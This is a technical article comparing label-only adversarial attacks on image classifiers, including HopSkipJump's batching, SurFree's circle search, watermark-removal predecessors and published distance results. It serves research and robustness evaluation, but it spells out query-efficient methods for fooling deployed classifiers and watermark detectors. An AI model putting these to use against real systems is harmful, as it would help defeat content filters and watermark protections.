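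During a batch, the attacker queries images that are all almost exactly as far from the original as xₜ, so the distance hardly changes. The step then moves away from the original. Only the binary search can reduce the distance noticeably, and most of that reduction comes in its first few queries. A plot of the smallest distance found so far therefore has long flat stretches separated by sudden drops.

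HopSkipJump's fourth update ends at query 748, and the attack cannot visibly improve again until after query 973. A comparison at 950 queries would therefore include only four updates, while one at 1,000 would include the fifth. These plateaus get longer as the number of perturbations per update grows, from 100 in the first update to 648 in the 42nd. Averaging over many images may not smooth them out, because every image follows almost the same schedule.

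An attacker can shorten the plateaus with a smaller initial batch. If the attack starts with 10 perturbations instead of 100, and still increases the number with √t, it completes the first update after 63 queries instead of 153, and 17 updates within 1,000 queries. But each estimate uses a tenth as many labels, so its random error is about 3.2 times as large relative to the component along the normal. The binary searches also take 48% of the queries instead of 16%.

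The smaller batch helps most when even a rough direction brings a large gain, which can happen when the starting image is far away. Closer to the minimum, rough estimates are more likely to produce useless steps. The step length also shrinks with each update, whatever the batch size. The 17th update starts with a step length of 24% of the distance, so the extra updates are smaller than the first five.

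### Thresholds and batches in current software

Current software does not always use the paper's formulas. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump* contains a version for tabular data, in which d is the number of columns. According to a comment in the code, the perturbation sizes follow the original authors' program where it differs from the paper.

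| Setting for L2 attacks | Chen and colleagues' paper | Holistic AI's code |
|---|---|---|
| Search threshold | d^(−3/2) | 0.01 / √d |
| Queries per search if d = 150,528 | 26 | 16 |
| Perturbation size | distance / d | 0.01 × distance |
| Perturbation size in the first update | distance / d | 0.1 × the range of the input values |
| Batch size | 100√t | 100√t, up to 10,000 |

After the first update, both versions keep the same ratio between the threshold and the perturbation size, so a reasonable share of the perturbations still crosses a flat boundary. But for an input the size of an ImageNet photograph, the perturbation in Holistic AI's version is about 1,500 times larger than in the paper. This avoids most of the rounding trouble, but the theoretical bound on the bias no longer guarantees anything at that size. On CIFAR-10, the two sizes differ by a factor of only about 31, or three when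 compared with the size Chen and colleagues actually tested there.

The formula for ĝ gives no direction when all the labels in a batch are the same, because subtracting their mean leaves only zeros. The code then uses the plain average of the perturbations, with a minus sign if none was adversarial. On a nearly flat boundary, this average is close to a random direction, so the update will probably waste its queries.

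HEART, another Python library, also defaults to 50 iterations, an initial batch of 100 and a maximum batch of 10,000. The maximum has no effect in an ordinary run, because the batch size, 100√t, reaches 10,000 only at the ten-thousandth update, after tens of millions of queries. With Holistic AI's threshold, 50 iterations on an ImageNet-sized input use about 24,700 queries, not counting initialization.

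In the instructions for their program, Chen and colleagues explain that the "maxnumevals" setting limits the queries for one gradient estimate, not for the whole attack. A user who sets it to 1,000 and leaves the number of iterations unchanged may therefore use many thousands of queries. Chen and colleagues advise users to add their own query counter when comparing attacks.

Holistic AI's version also leaves out the last binary search. It returns the image right after the final step away from the boundary, although the boundary point just before that step may have been closer to the original image. This can make the reported distance up to 14% larger with the default 50 iterations and up to 45% larger with five.

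If the user supplies no starting image, the program tries up to 100 random ones, and if none has the required label, it returns the original unchanged. This failure is most likely in a targeted attack with many classes. The unchanged image has an L2 distance of zero, so an evaluator who averages distances without checking the labels will count the failed attack as a success with zero perturbation.

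## How does SurFree manage without a gradient estimate?

SurFree, by Maho and colleagues, never estimates the boundary's normal. It draws a random direction, looks for a closer adversarial image in the plane that contains this direction, and then tries another.

### The objection to paying for an estimate

HopSkipJump's adversarial image doesn't move while the attack queries a batch of small perturbations to estimate the gradient, so its distance from the original plateaus. Maho and colleagues doubt that the resulting direction is worth so many queries. They found the same plateaus in two later attacks: QEBA, which runs HopSkipJump with perturbations from a restricted subspace, and GeoDA, which treats the boundary as flat and searches from the original image along the estimated normal.

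An older criticism of substitute networks is that training them uses up many queries before the attacker has a single adversarial image. Maho and colleagues extend this criticism to gradient estimates. They observe that smaller query batches in HopSkipJump give less accurate directions and smaller reductions in the perturbation, but allow more reductions, and they conclude that batch size doesn't affect the speed of convergence. They therefore reduce the batch to zero and use the queries to explore more directions.

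That last step, to zero perturbations, is a gamble because it gives up the information about the normal that even ten perturbations would provide. Maho and colleagues write only of a "hope" that more directions will make up for the loss. Whether they do depends on how much the attack can gain from a random direction.

### Why the best candidates lie on a circle

Let d be the distance from the original image xₒ to the current boundary point, and let u be the direction between them, with length 1. SurFree draws a random direction v, also of length 1 and perpendicular to u. Two numbers describe any candidate in the plane of u and v: its angle θ from u towards v, and the fraction α by which it reduces the distance. The candidate is

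z = xₒ + d(1 − α)(cos θ · u + sin θ · v).

Now suppose that the boundary cuts this plane in a straight line. Let ψ be the angle between u and the normal of that line within the plane. The attacker doesn't know ψ. If θ and ψ are both positive, the candidate is adversarial when

(1 − (1 − α) cos θ) / ((1 − α) sin θ) ≤ tan ψ.

The attacker controls everything on the left side, and the only unknown is ψ on the right. Whatever ψ is, a smaller left side gives the candidate a better chance. For a given reduction α, the left side is smallest when cos θ = 1 − α, where it equals tan θ, so the condition becomes θ ≤ ψ. The case of negative angles is symmetric.

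A candidate at angle θ should therefore be at distance d cos θ from the original. These points form a circle whose diameter joins the original to the current boundary point. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, gives the geometric reason: the shortest line from the original to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and any angle inscribed across a circle's diameter is a right angle. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the circle drawn from the attacker's position at a height of four units passes through the closest boundary point, at height zero.

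Points on the circle are adversarial from the current boundary point up to angle ψ and have the original label beyond it. Because the label changes only once, a binary search over the angle can find ψ. The distance there is d cos ψ, the smallest possible in the plane.

Every candidate on the circle is also closer to the original than the current point. Any adversarial candidate is therefore an immediate improvement, even if the boundary is curved. A poor update in HopSkipJump can increase the distance, but SurFree keeps its current image when a direction yields no adversarial candidate.

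The Boundary Attack also tries random directions, but with its usual starting step sizes, a 1% reduction on a flat boundary needs an angle ψ of about 45 degrees. On SurFree's circle, a 1% reduction comes with a sideways move of about 14%, and an angle of 8 degrees is enough.

### One iteration

Like HopSkipJump, SurFree starts from a noisy version of the original and reaches the boundary by binary search. An iteration then runs as follows:

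1. Draw a random direction. Remove its components along u and along up to 100 earlier directions, then rescale it to length 1. On MNIST the attack draws from all pixels, and on ImageNet from a restricted set of image frequencies.
2. Query the circle at the largest permitted angle, first on the positive side and then on the negative side. Repeat at two thirds and one third of that angle, and stop at the first adversarial image. The largest angle starts at 30 degrees, so the first direction gets tests at +30, −30, +20, −20, +10 and −10 degrees.
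3. If a test succeeds, run a binary search between that angle and the next larger one on the same side. Use at most 10 steps, and stop early if the remaining range is below 1% of d. The result becomes the new boundary point, and the largest angle grows by about 2%.
4. If all six tests fail, give up the direction, reduce the largest angle by 2%, and draw again.

Maho and colleagues chose the number of angle sizes (T = 3) and the other settings empirically. SurFree tests the largest angle first because it reduces the perturbation most if it works.

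Removing earlier directions from each new one avoids repeated work. On a flat boundary, once the search has found the best point in a plane, moving further along the same direction gains nothing. For MNIST, 100 stored directions account for about 13% of the squared length of a new random direction, so removing them has a noticeable effect. For an ImageNet photograph, they would account for less than 0.1% if the new direction were drawn uniformly from the full pixel space.

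SurFree divides the largest angle by 0.98 after a success and multiplies it by 0.98 after a failure, so these changes cancel out when successes and failures are equally common. If ψ is usually too small for any test to succeed, the largest angle shrinks until about half of the directions work.

SurFree uses six queries on a direction that fails and at most 16 on one that succeeds. It therefore tries at least 62 directions in a thousand queries, not counting initialization, while HopSkipJump completes five updates in the same number. The printed pseudocode appears to have an indexing error. Read literally, it discards a direction if only the sixth test succeeds.

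### A worked example

Suppose that the current distance is 10 and that ψ is 25 degrees for the direction just drawn. The attacker knows only the distance.

| Query | Angle | Distance from the original | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30° | 8.66 | original |
| 2 | −30° | 8.66 | original |
| 3 | +20° | 9.40 | adversarial |
| 4 | +25° | 9.06 | adversarial (on the boundary) |
| 5 | +27.5° | 8.87 | original |

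The third query reduces the distance by 6%. The binary search then works between 20 and 30 degrees, and its first midpoint, 25 degrees, happens to be the optimum. The larger angles tested in later steps all fail. The search stops after five halvings, when the interval measured along the circle is less than 1% of the distance. The iteration therefore uses eight queries and ends at distance 9.06. The largest angle rises to 30.6 degrees.

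If ψ were 8 degrees, all six tests would fail. The attack would miss a reduction of about 1% in distance and try another direction with a largest angle of 29.4 degrees. If ψ were 50 degrees, the first test would succeed, but the search would cover only the range from 30 to 40 degrees. The distance would fall to about 7.66 instead of the possible 6.43, leaving the remaining reduction to later iterations.

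### Correcting for a curved boundary

SurFree has an optional interpolation step for boundaries that curve slightly. After the search on the circle has found an angle θ*, the attack searches for another boundary point along the line at half that angle. It fits a parabola through the boundary distances at the angles 0, θ*/2 and θ*, then runs one more binary search along the line at the angle where the parabola is lowest. The closest boundary point found becomes the new current point.

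Suppose again that d is 10 and ψ is 25 degrees, but the boundary is now an arc of radius 10 that bulges towards the original. The search on the circle ends at 16.7 degrees, with a distance of 9.58. The parabola gives 12.5 degrees, the best point in the plane, where the distance is 9.53. On a flat boundary, the parabola would give 24.3 degrees, which is no better than the 25 degrees already found. Even on this strongly curved arc, two extra binary searches reduce the distance by only 0.5%.

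Maho and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile on 100 correctly classified MNIST digits. The target was a small network with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 99.14% accuracy. They compared sign search alone with the full method, each with and without interpolation, over the first 1,000 queries. They also attacked one digit 20 times to see how much the random directions affected the result.

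Sign search alone was competitive only at the beginning. It uses fewer queries per direction but misses part of the possible reduction, so the worked example stops at 9.40 instead of 9.06. Interpolation sometimes reduced the perturbation substantially, but the results varied widely from run to run and the extra searches slowed the attack. The full method without interpolation gave the best balance.

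Maho and colleagues conclude that assuming a flat boundary is good enough to reduce the distance quickly. The experiment supports this for one small network, but it does not show that the boundary is flat, because interpolation could lose just by using too many queries, even where the boundary curves. All 20 runs also used a single digit, so their variation is little guide to results on other digits.

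They also found that using more than three angle sizes brought no benefit, because the binary search refines the angle anyway. The rate at which the largest angle changes hardly mattered as long as it was above zero. At zero, the smallest angle tested would stay at 10 degrees throughout the run, and the attack would stall once few directions had a ψ that large.

### How flat are real boundaries?

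*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that near natural images the decision boundary is flat in most directions and significantly curved in only a few, which different images share. This helps SurFree, since a random direction mostly combines flat ones.

Curvature also depends on whether the attack is targeted. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) traced the boundary in one plane for each of five untargeted and five targeted attacks. The boundary had low curvature in the untargeted attacks but curved strongly around a narrow adversarial region in the targeted ones, as expected when only one class out of a thousand counts as success. Ten traces are a small sample, and each plane contained an estimated normal rather than a purely random direction.

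Sun measured curvature on many more images by fitting circles to the boundary during targeted attacks. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average logarithm of the curvature was between 3.2 and 3.5. Sun measures curvature relative to the current distance, so if these are natural logarithms, the typical radius is about a thirtieth of that distance. In the worked example, an adversarial region this narrow would reduce the best available distance from 10 to only about 9.97, while a flat boundary would reduce it to 9.06.

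Maho and colleagues describe a targeted version of SurFree that starts from an image of the target class, but they report only untargeted experiments. Reza and colleagues treat SurFree as an untargeted attack, and the curvature measurements give a reason to expect little from the targeted version.

Networks trained to resist attacks have flatter boundaries. Sun's averages for three such ResNet-50 networks were between 0.2 and 2.4. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also found that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, makes boundaries more linear. SurFree's main assumption may therefore hold better on a defended network than on an ordinary one.

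### What the convergence argument proves

On a flat boundary, SurFree's idealised version reaches the closest adversarial image. Each search turns u towards the boundary's normal as far as the current plane allows. If every new direction is perpendicular to all earlier ones, one pass through all of them brings u exactly onto the normal.

But a full pass requires as many directions as the image has values, minus one. The flat-boundary model also shows how far a partial pass gets. Let h be the smallest possible distance, d the starting distance and c = h/d. With exact searches, the distance after k out of n random directions is roughly

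h / √(c² + (1 − c²)k/n).

The table applies this to a start at distance 10 with the closest point at distance 1.

| Share of directions searched | Distance | Directions on MNIST | Directions on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 | 8 | 1,505 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 78 | 15,053 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 392 | 75,264 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 783 | 150,527 |

On MNIST, a thousand queries can therefore cover much of the distance. On ImageNet, at six queries per direction, even the first row would take about 9,000 queries. The convergence result therefore cannot explain fast progress on photographs. There, SurFree depends on its restricted set of frequencies to provide better directions than uniform noise.

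The implemented attack also departs from the ideal one by storing only 100 directions, stopping each search early, and abandoning any direction whose ψ is below a third of the largest angle. An attacker who knew ψ for every direction could search the most productive ones first, but measuring ψ would take the queries that SurFree is designed to save.

For curved boundaries, Maho and colleagues compare SurFree to coordinate descent, which minimises a function by changing one coordinate at a time. They claim that if the boundary is smooth and convex, repeatedly cycling through the directions leads to a local minimum, and they cite Nesterov's *Efficiency of coordinate descent methods on huge-scale optimization problems* (2010). But Nesterov's guarantees cover coordinates chosen at random, and he warns that for a cyclic order, convergence is difficult to prove and its speed is "almost impossible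 to estimate".

His guarantees also assume that the function is smooth and convex, and that the method can obtain its slope along each coordinate. SurFree has only labels, and the distance to a network's boundary may not be a smooth or convex function of the direction.

Maho and colleagues also cite Nesterov's result that random coordinate descent converges, on average, about as fast as full gradient descent does in the worst case. Nesterov's bound on the remaining error after k steps is proportional to n/k, where n is the number of coordinates. The error of gradient descent depends on n in the same way only for the least favourable functions, and for others it needs far fewer steps. Each of its steps takes more work, though, particularly when the attacker has to estimate the gradient from labels. Maho and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments conflict and need further investigation.

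Reza and colleagues later ran SurFree's semicircle search in a plane that contains an estimated normal. Their attack reached smaller median distances than SurFree on ImageNet, and they concluded that skipping the estimate does not save queries. The result is not evidence against SurFree's geometry, which their attack also uses, but it weakens the case for choosing the plane at random.

### Ancestors in watermark removal

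Attacks similar to label-only attacks appeared earlier in research on digital watermarks, which are invisible marks hidden in images. A watermark detector reports only whether the mark is present, so it works like a classifier with two labels. An attacker who wants to remove the mark with the smallest change to the image faces the same problem as in a label-only attack. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) pointed out this similarity and transferred defences between the two fields.

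According to Maho and colleagues, watermark researchers had been developing the main techniques behind these attacks since 1997: binary search to the boundary, gradient estimation at a boundary point, and a reduced set of directions. Maho and colleagues describe HopSkipJump as very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack. Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González designed that attack to need only the detector's yes-or-no output (*The blind Newton sensitivity attack*, 2006).

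Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, describe an attack that scales random noise until the image lies on the detector's boundary. It changes one component of the noise slightly, searches for the boundary again, and records how the squared distance has changed. Repeating this for every component gives the gradient of the squared distance. The attack then steps against this gradient, shortening the step by 30% at a time until the distance falls, and starts again from the new point.

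Comesaña and Pérez-González's attack resembles HopSkipJump in outline but needs far more queries. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 components, and each one needs its own binary search, so a full iteration takes millions of detector calls. HopSkipJump gets a rough direction from a few hundred queries. Comesaña and Pérez-González could make that many calls only because they had first recovered the watermark's secret key, which let them run the detector on their own computers.

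Their target came from Break Our Watermarking System, a contest in 2005 and 2006 in which participants had to remove the marks from three images with as little distortion as possible. Furon, one of SurFree's authors, took part with two colleagues. The contest also produced the attack that most influenced SurFree. In *Tangential sensitivity analysis of watermarks using prior information*, Earl (2007) followed the boundary without estimating its normal and scaled the search directions to make the changes harder to see. SurFree's interpolation step also comes from this attack. Earl's stated reason for avoiding the normal was that the method would then work even where a plane approximates the boundary badly. SurFree, however, relies on a flat boundary to choose its candidates.

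Earl's attack needed slightly more than 1,500 detector calls per image. The typical change was about 3 to 5 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 after one full iteration of the Blind Newton attack. Comesaña and Pérez-González attribute much of the reduction in calls to how Earl's attack scaled the search directions. SurFree adopted both this scaling idea and the random search, so its speed on photographs may be due as much to its choice of directions as to not estimating the gradient.

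## What distances do the original papers report on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet?

Chen and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and HopSkipJump had the smaller median distance at every query count they tabulated. Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with HopSkipJump on ImageNet and found that SurFree reached small distances more often with up to 2,000 queries. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack until it converged, so their distances show how small a change it finds with almost unlimited queries. These figures date from 2017 to 2020, before other researchers re-ran the attacks on common networks.

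The experiments differ too much for their numbers to form a single ranking.

| | Brendel and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Maho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | nine-layer network, 1,000 images | network with two convolutional layers, 1,000 images | network with two convolutional layers, 100 images for comparing SurFree's variants |
| CIFAR-10 | nine-layer network, 1,000 images | 20-layer ResNet and 121-layer DenseNet, 1,000 images | none |
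| ImageNet | VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, 250 images | 50-layer ResNet, 100 images | ResNet-18, 350 images |
| Statistic | median squared error per value | median L2 distance | mean L2 distance and success rate |
| Queries per image | about 1.2 million on ResNet-50 | up to 25,000 | up to 10,000 |

Chen et al. and Maho et al. attacked only images that the network classified correctly. Brendel et al. say they drew theirs at random from the validation set. If some of these were already misclassified, and so needed no change, their medians would be lower than for correctly classified images alone.

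Chen and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs from just ten classes. Even if these were a random sample, the true median distance could plausibly lie anywhere between the 40th and the 61st smallest distances measured. This uncertainty affects the reported distances more than the comparison between the attacks, because all the attacks were tested on the same photographs.

### Converting squared errors to L2 distances

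Applying the conversion described earlier to Brendel and colleagues' median squared errors gives these median L2 distances:

- MNIST: √(784 × 0.0036) = √2.82 = 1.68
- CIFAR-10: √(3,072 × 0.0000056) = √0.0172 = 0.13
- ImageNet, ResNet-50: √(150,528 × 0.0000001) = √0.0151 = 0.12

Taking the square root of the median squared distance gives the median distance, but this doesn't work for means. For example, if the distances are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14, their squares are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 196. The median of the squares is 4, and its square root is 2, the correct median distance. The mean of the squares is 41.2, and its square root is 6.4, although the mean distance is only 4. With an even number of images, the median averages the two middle values, so the square root may be slightly off, but the difference is negligible here.

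The results are on the 0-to-1 scale only if the errors are, but Brendel and colleagues describe their pixel values as running from 0 to 255. Their results for Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack can be used to check the scale. They used the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 network designs as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced that attack and measured distances on pixels from 0 to 1.

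| Carlini and Wagner's attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own mean, easiest target class | 1.36 | 0.17 |
| Brendel and colleagues' median, untargeted, converted | 1.31 | 0.15 |
| Their own mean, average target class | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| Brendel and colleagues' median, targeted, converted | 1.94 | 0.30 |

The values agree to within about 15%. If the errors were on the 0-to-255 scale, the first converted distance would be about 0.005 instead of 1.31. Foolbox's release notes, as reproduced on the package site Safety, also suggest a 0-to-1 scale. The library has measured distances relative to the permitted pixel range since version 0.4, and Brendel and colleagues used version 0.10.0 for two of their gradient attacks.

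Brendel and colleagues do not state the size of their ImageNet images, so the conversion in the table below assumes 224 by 224 pixels for VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and 299 by 299 for Inception-v3, the size that Carlini and Wagner used. If the ResNet-50 images were also 299 by 299, the Boundary Attack's distance on that model would be 0.16 instead of 0.12.

| Attack, median L2 distance after conversion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
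|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-gradient sign method, untargeted | 5.74 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool, untargeted | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner, untargeted | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Carlini and Wagner, targeted | 1.94 | 0.30 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 2.26 | 0.32 | 1.22 | – | – |

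In the untargeted tests, the Boundary Attack did about as well as attacks that use the network's gradient. Its median was 28% larger than Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST but smaller on the other four networks, including by a third on ResNet-50. DeepFool had the smallest median on all three ImageNet networks. In the targeted tests, the Boundary Attack's median was always larger than Carlini and Wagner's, by 5% on CIFAR-10, 16% on MNIST and 32% on VGG-19.

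Where Carlini and Wagner's attack has the larger median, it must have missed the closest adversarial image for at least some pictures. Brendel and colleagues ran it with its default settings, so these figures don't show the best it can do.

DeepFool's distances also vary greatly between papers. Carlini and Wagner measured means of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on Inception-v3 with their own implementation, while Brendel and colleagues got medians of 0.13 and 0.12 with Foolbox's. The different implementations and the use of means in one paper and medians in the other are likelier causes than a pixel-scale error, which would produce a factor of 255 rather than about seven.

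### MNIST

Chen and colleagues report these median L2 distances for 1,000 digits, spread evenly over the ten classes:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 5.41 | 5.38 | 1.98 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 3.26 | 2.24 | 1.96 |

After 1,000 queries, the typical change per pixel is about 56 brightness levels out of 255 for the untargeted Boundary Attack and 22 for HopSkipJump. By 20,000 queries, both are close to 14.

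The Boundary Attack's median distance was smaller for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones at 1,000 and 5,000 queries, even though the targeted task is harder. The starting images probably explain this, because a real digit of the target class can be closer to the original than a digit blended with noise. At 5,000 queries, the attack had improved so little that its median distance still depended heavily on the starting image. By 20,000 queries, the targeted distance was larger.

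HopSkipJump's median distance for untargeted attacks fell by only 11% between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so the Boundary Attack could catch up. Chen and colleagues note that HopSkipJump converges in fewer queries on MNIST than on the other datasets.

The Boundary Attack's median of 1.50 after 20,000 queries is smaller than the 1.68 that Brendel and colleagues measured at convergence. More queries cannot increase the smallest distance found so far, so the difference must come from the network, the images or the program. Carlini and Wagner warn that distances on different models are not directly comparable, and here changing the experiment changes the distance by more than the final gap between the two attacks.

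### CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues attacked two networks on CIFAR-10, again with 1,000 images:

| Network and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Boundary Attack, untargeted | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, HopSkipJump, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ResNet, Boundary Attack, targeted | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| ResNet, HopSkipJump, targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
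| DenseNet, Boundary Attack, untargeted | 2.57 | 2.12 | 0.21 |
| DenseNet, HopSkipJump, untargeted | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| DenseNet, Boundary Attack, targeted | 7.70 | 5.33 | 0.35 |
| DenseNet, HopSkipJump, targeted | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The DenseNet has six times as many layers as the ResNet, but the untargeted distances are similar. Chen and colleagues conclude that architecture has little influence on label-only attacks if the training method and data stay the same. The targeted distances support this less well, since the Boundary Attack's median after 20,000 queries is 0.59 on one network and 0.35 on the other.

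Within 1,000 queries, untargeted HopSkipJump kept the typical change to 4 brightness levels or less for 70% to 90% of images in CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. The targeted version needed 2,000 to 5,000 queries for the same result, which the other attacks did not achieve even with 25,000.

Chen and colleagues also compare targeted HopSkipJump with the mean distance of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner report on CIFAR-10, and find that it reaches a similar distance after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. But Chen and colleagues report a median rather than a mean, and they use networks they describe as close to the state of the art, while Carlini and Wagner's network has 80% accuracy. The distances are of the same order, but we can't tell from this comparison which attack comes closer to the smallest possible perturbation.

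The converged Boundary Attack's converted median of 0.13 equals HopSkipJump's median after 20,000 queries on the ResNet. The two attacks were run on different networks, so the match may be a coincidence and does not prove that HopSkipJump had converged.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used a pre-trained ResNet with 50 layers and photographs of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
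|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Untargeted HopSkipJump's typical change per value is 6.4 brightness levels after 1,000 queries and 0.6 after 20,000. Targeted attacks are much slower. HopSkipJump's targeted median distance after 20,000 queries is still larger than its untargeted median after 1,000. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries. They suspect that the number of queries needed depends on image size and the smoothness of the boundary.

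When run to convergence, the Boundary Attack reaches a converted median of 0.12 on ResNet-50. After 20,000 queries, the medians are 0.84 for HopSkipJump and 2.71 for the Boundary Attack, about seven times and more than twenty times as large. The converged result comes from different photographs and perhaps a different network, since the papers cite different descriptions of the ResNet design. Still, gaps this wide suggest that neither attack was near the minimum after 20,000 queries.

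Chen and colleagues' comparison with gradient attacks is too favourable to HopSkipJump here. They write that untargeted HopSkipJump matches Carlini and Wagner's distance of 0.96 after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but 0.96 is Carlini and Wagner's mean for targeted attacks on Inception-v3. The same table gives 0.32 for untargeted attacks, while HopSkipJump's untargeted median was still 0.84 after 20,000 queries. HopSkipJump's targeted median of 10.95 is more than eleven times the targeted 0.96, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted version cannot compete within 25,000 queries.

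Perturbations as small as 0.12 can also be lost when an image is saved, because ordinary image files store only whole brightness levels, which are 1/255 apart on the 0-to-1 scale. If both images use whole levels, a picture at distance 0.12 can differ from its original in at most about 980 of its 150,528 values. An attack that spreads tiny changes over the whole photograph will therefore lose most of them. Carlini and Wagner rounded their adversarial images to whole levels before counting successes, and they criticise most earlier work for ignoring the issue.

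Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities, with pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. A few pictures had squared errors of about 0.0000001, as on ImageNet, but most had errors between 0.001 and 0.01. For colour pictures of this size, errors in that range correspond to L2 distances of roughly 5 to 17, compared with 0.05 for the easiest pictures. Brendel and colleagues judged these models harder to attack than ImageNet networks such as VGG-19.

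### How the gap changes with the query budget

Dividing the Boundary Attack's median by HopSkipJump's shows how far apart the two attacks are in each test:

| Test | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, targeted | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | 5.0 | 11 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, targeted | 3.1 | 14 | 2.8 |
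| CIFAR-10 DenseNet, untargeted | 5.4 | 12 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet, targeted | 4.4 | 16 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 3.8 | 14 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

After 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump reach nearly the same median distance on MNIST, but in the untargeted ImageNet test the Boundary Attack's median is still more than three times as large as HopSkipJump's. In the targeted ImageNet test, the ratio is still growing at that point, having started small because both attacks had barely moved from their starting images after 1,000 queries.

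In all six tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, HopSkipJump had a smaller median distance after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack had after 20,000. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's median after 20,000 queries was smaller than HopSkipJump's after 5,000 in both the untargeted and the targeted test.

The ratio peaks at 5,000 queries in most tests because the Boundary Attack starts slowly. On ImageNet, its median distance in untargeted attacks fell by about 3.5% per thousand queries between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and by about 15% per thousand from there to 20,000. This fits the problem with its initial step sizes described earlier.

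A comparison at a single budget can therefore be misleading. Chen and colleagues also tested Opt, a label-only attack that turns the search into a continuous optimisation problem. Opt had a smaller median distance than the Boundary Attack in all eight tests above after 5,000 queries, but a larger one in all eight after 20,000.

### SurFree against HopSkipJump, GeoDA and QEBA

Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with HopSkipJump, GeoDA and QEBA on 350 ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Every attack started from the same adversarial image. Their ResNet-18 classifies 69.76% of photographs correctly. An earlier version of their paper mistakenly gives the error rate, 30.24%, as the accuracy.

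The table shows the share of photographs for which each attack got within a given L2 distance:

| Queries | Distance threshold | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 56% | 79% | 71% | 90% |
| 500 | 10 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 500 | 5 | 7% | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 88% | 93% | 88% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 9% | 21% | 30% | 31% |
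| 2,000 | 30 | 98% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 13% | 39% | 47% | 50% |

SurFree has the highest rate in every row. With 500 queries, it got more photographs within distance 5, and within distance 10, than HopSkipJump did with 2,000. But its lead over QEBA is sometimes tiny. At 1,000 queries and distance 5, the lead is one percentage point, or about four photographs.

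Some of SurFree's advantage over HopSkipJump may come from searching only a restricted set of image frequencies, since HopSkipJump searched in all pixel directions. Maho and colleagues ran HopSkipJump with initial batches of 10 and of 100, but did not label the success rates with the batch size used.

With more queries, the order changes. QEBA took the lead at around 3,750 queries, and the mean distances after 10,000 were:

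| Attack | Mean L2 distance after 10,000 queries |
|---|---|
| QEBA | 2.09 |
| SurFree | 2.72 |
| HopSkipJump, initial batch of 10 | 3.48 |
| GeoDA | 4.63 |

On MNIST, Maho and colleagues state that SurFree finds the smallest perturbations up to about 5,000 queries, but they give no distances. SurFree drew its search directions from all pixels in this test, so its lead over HopSkipJump cannot come from restricting the search to certain frequencies. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST test, HopSkipJump's distance shrank little after 5,000 queries, so any lead SurFree had at that point may have been small.

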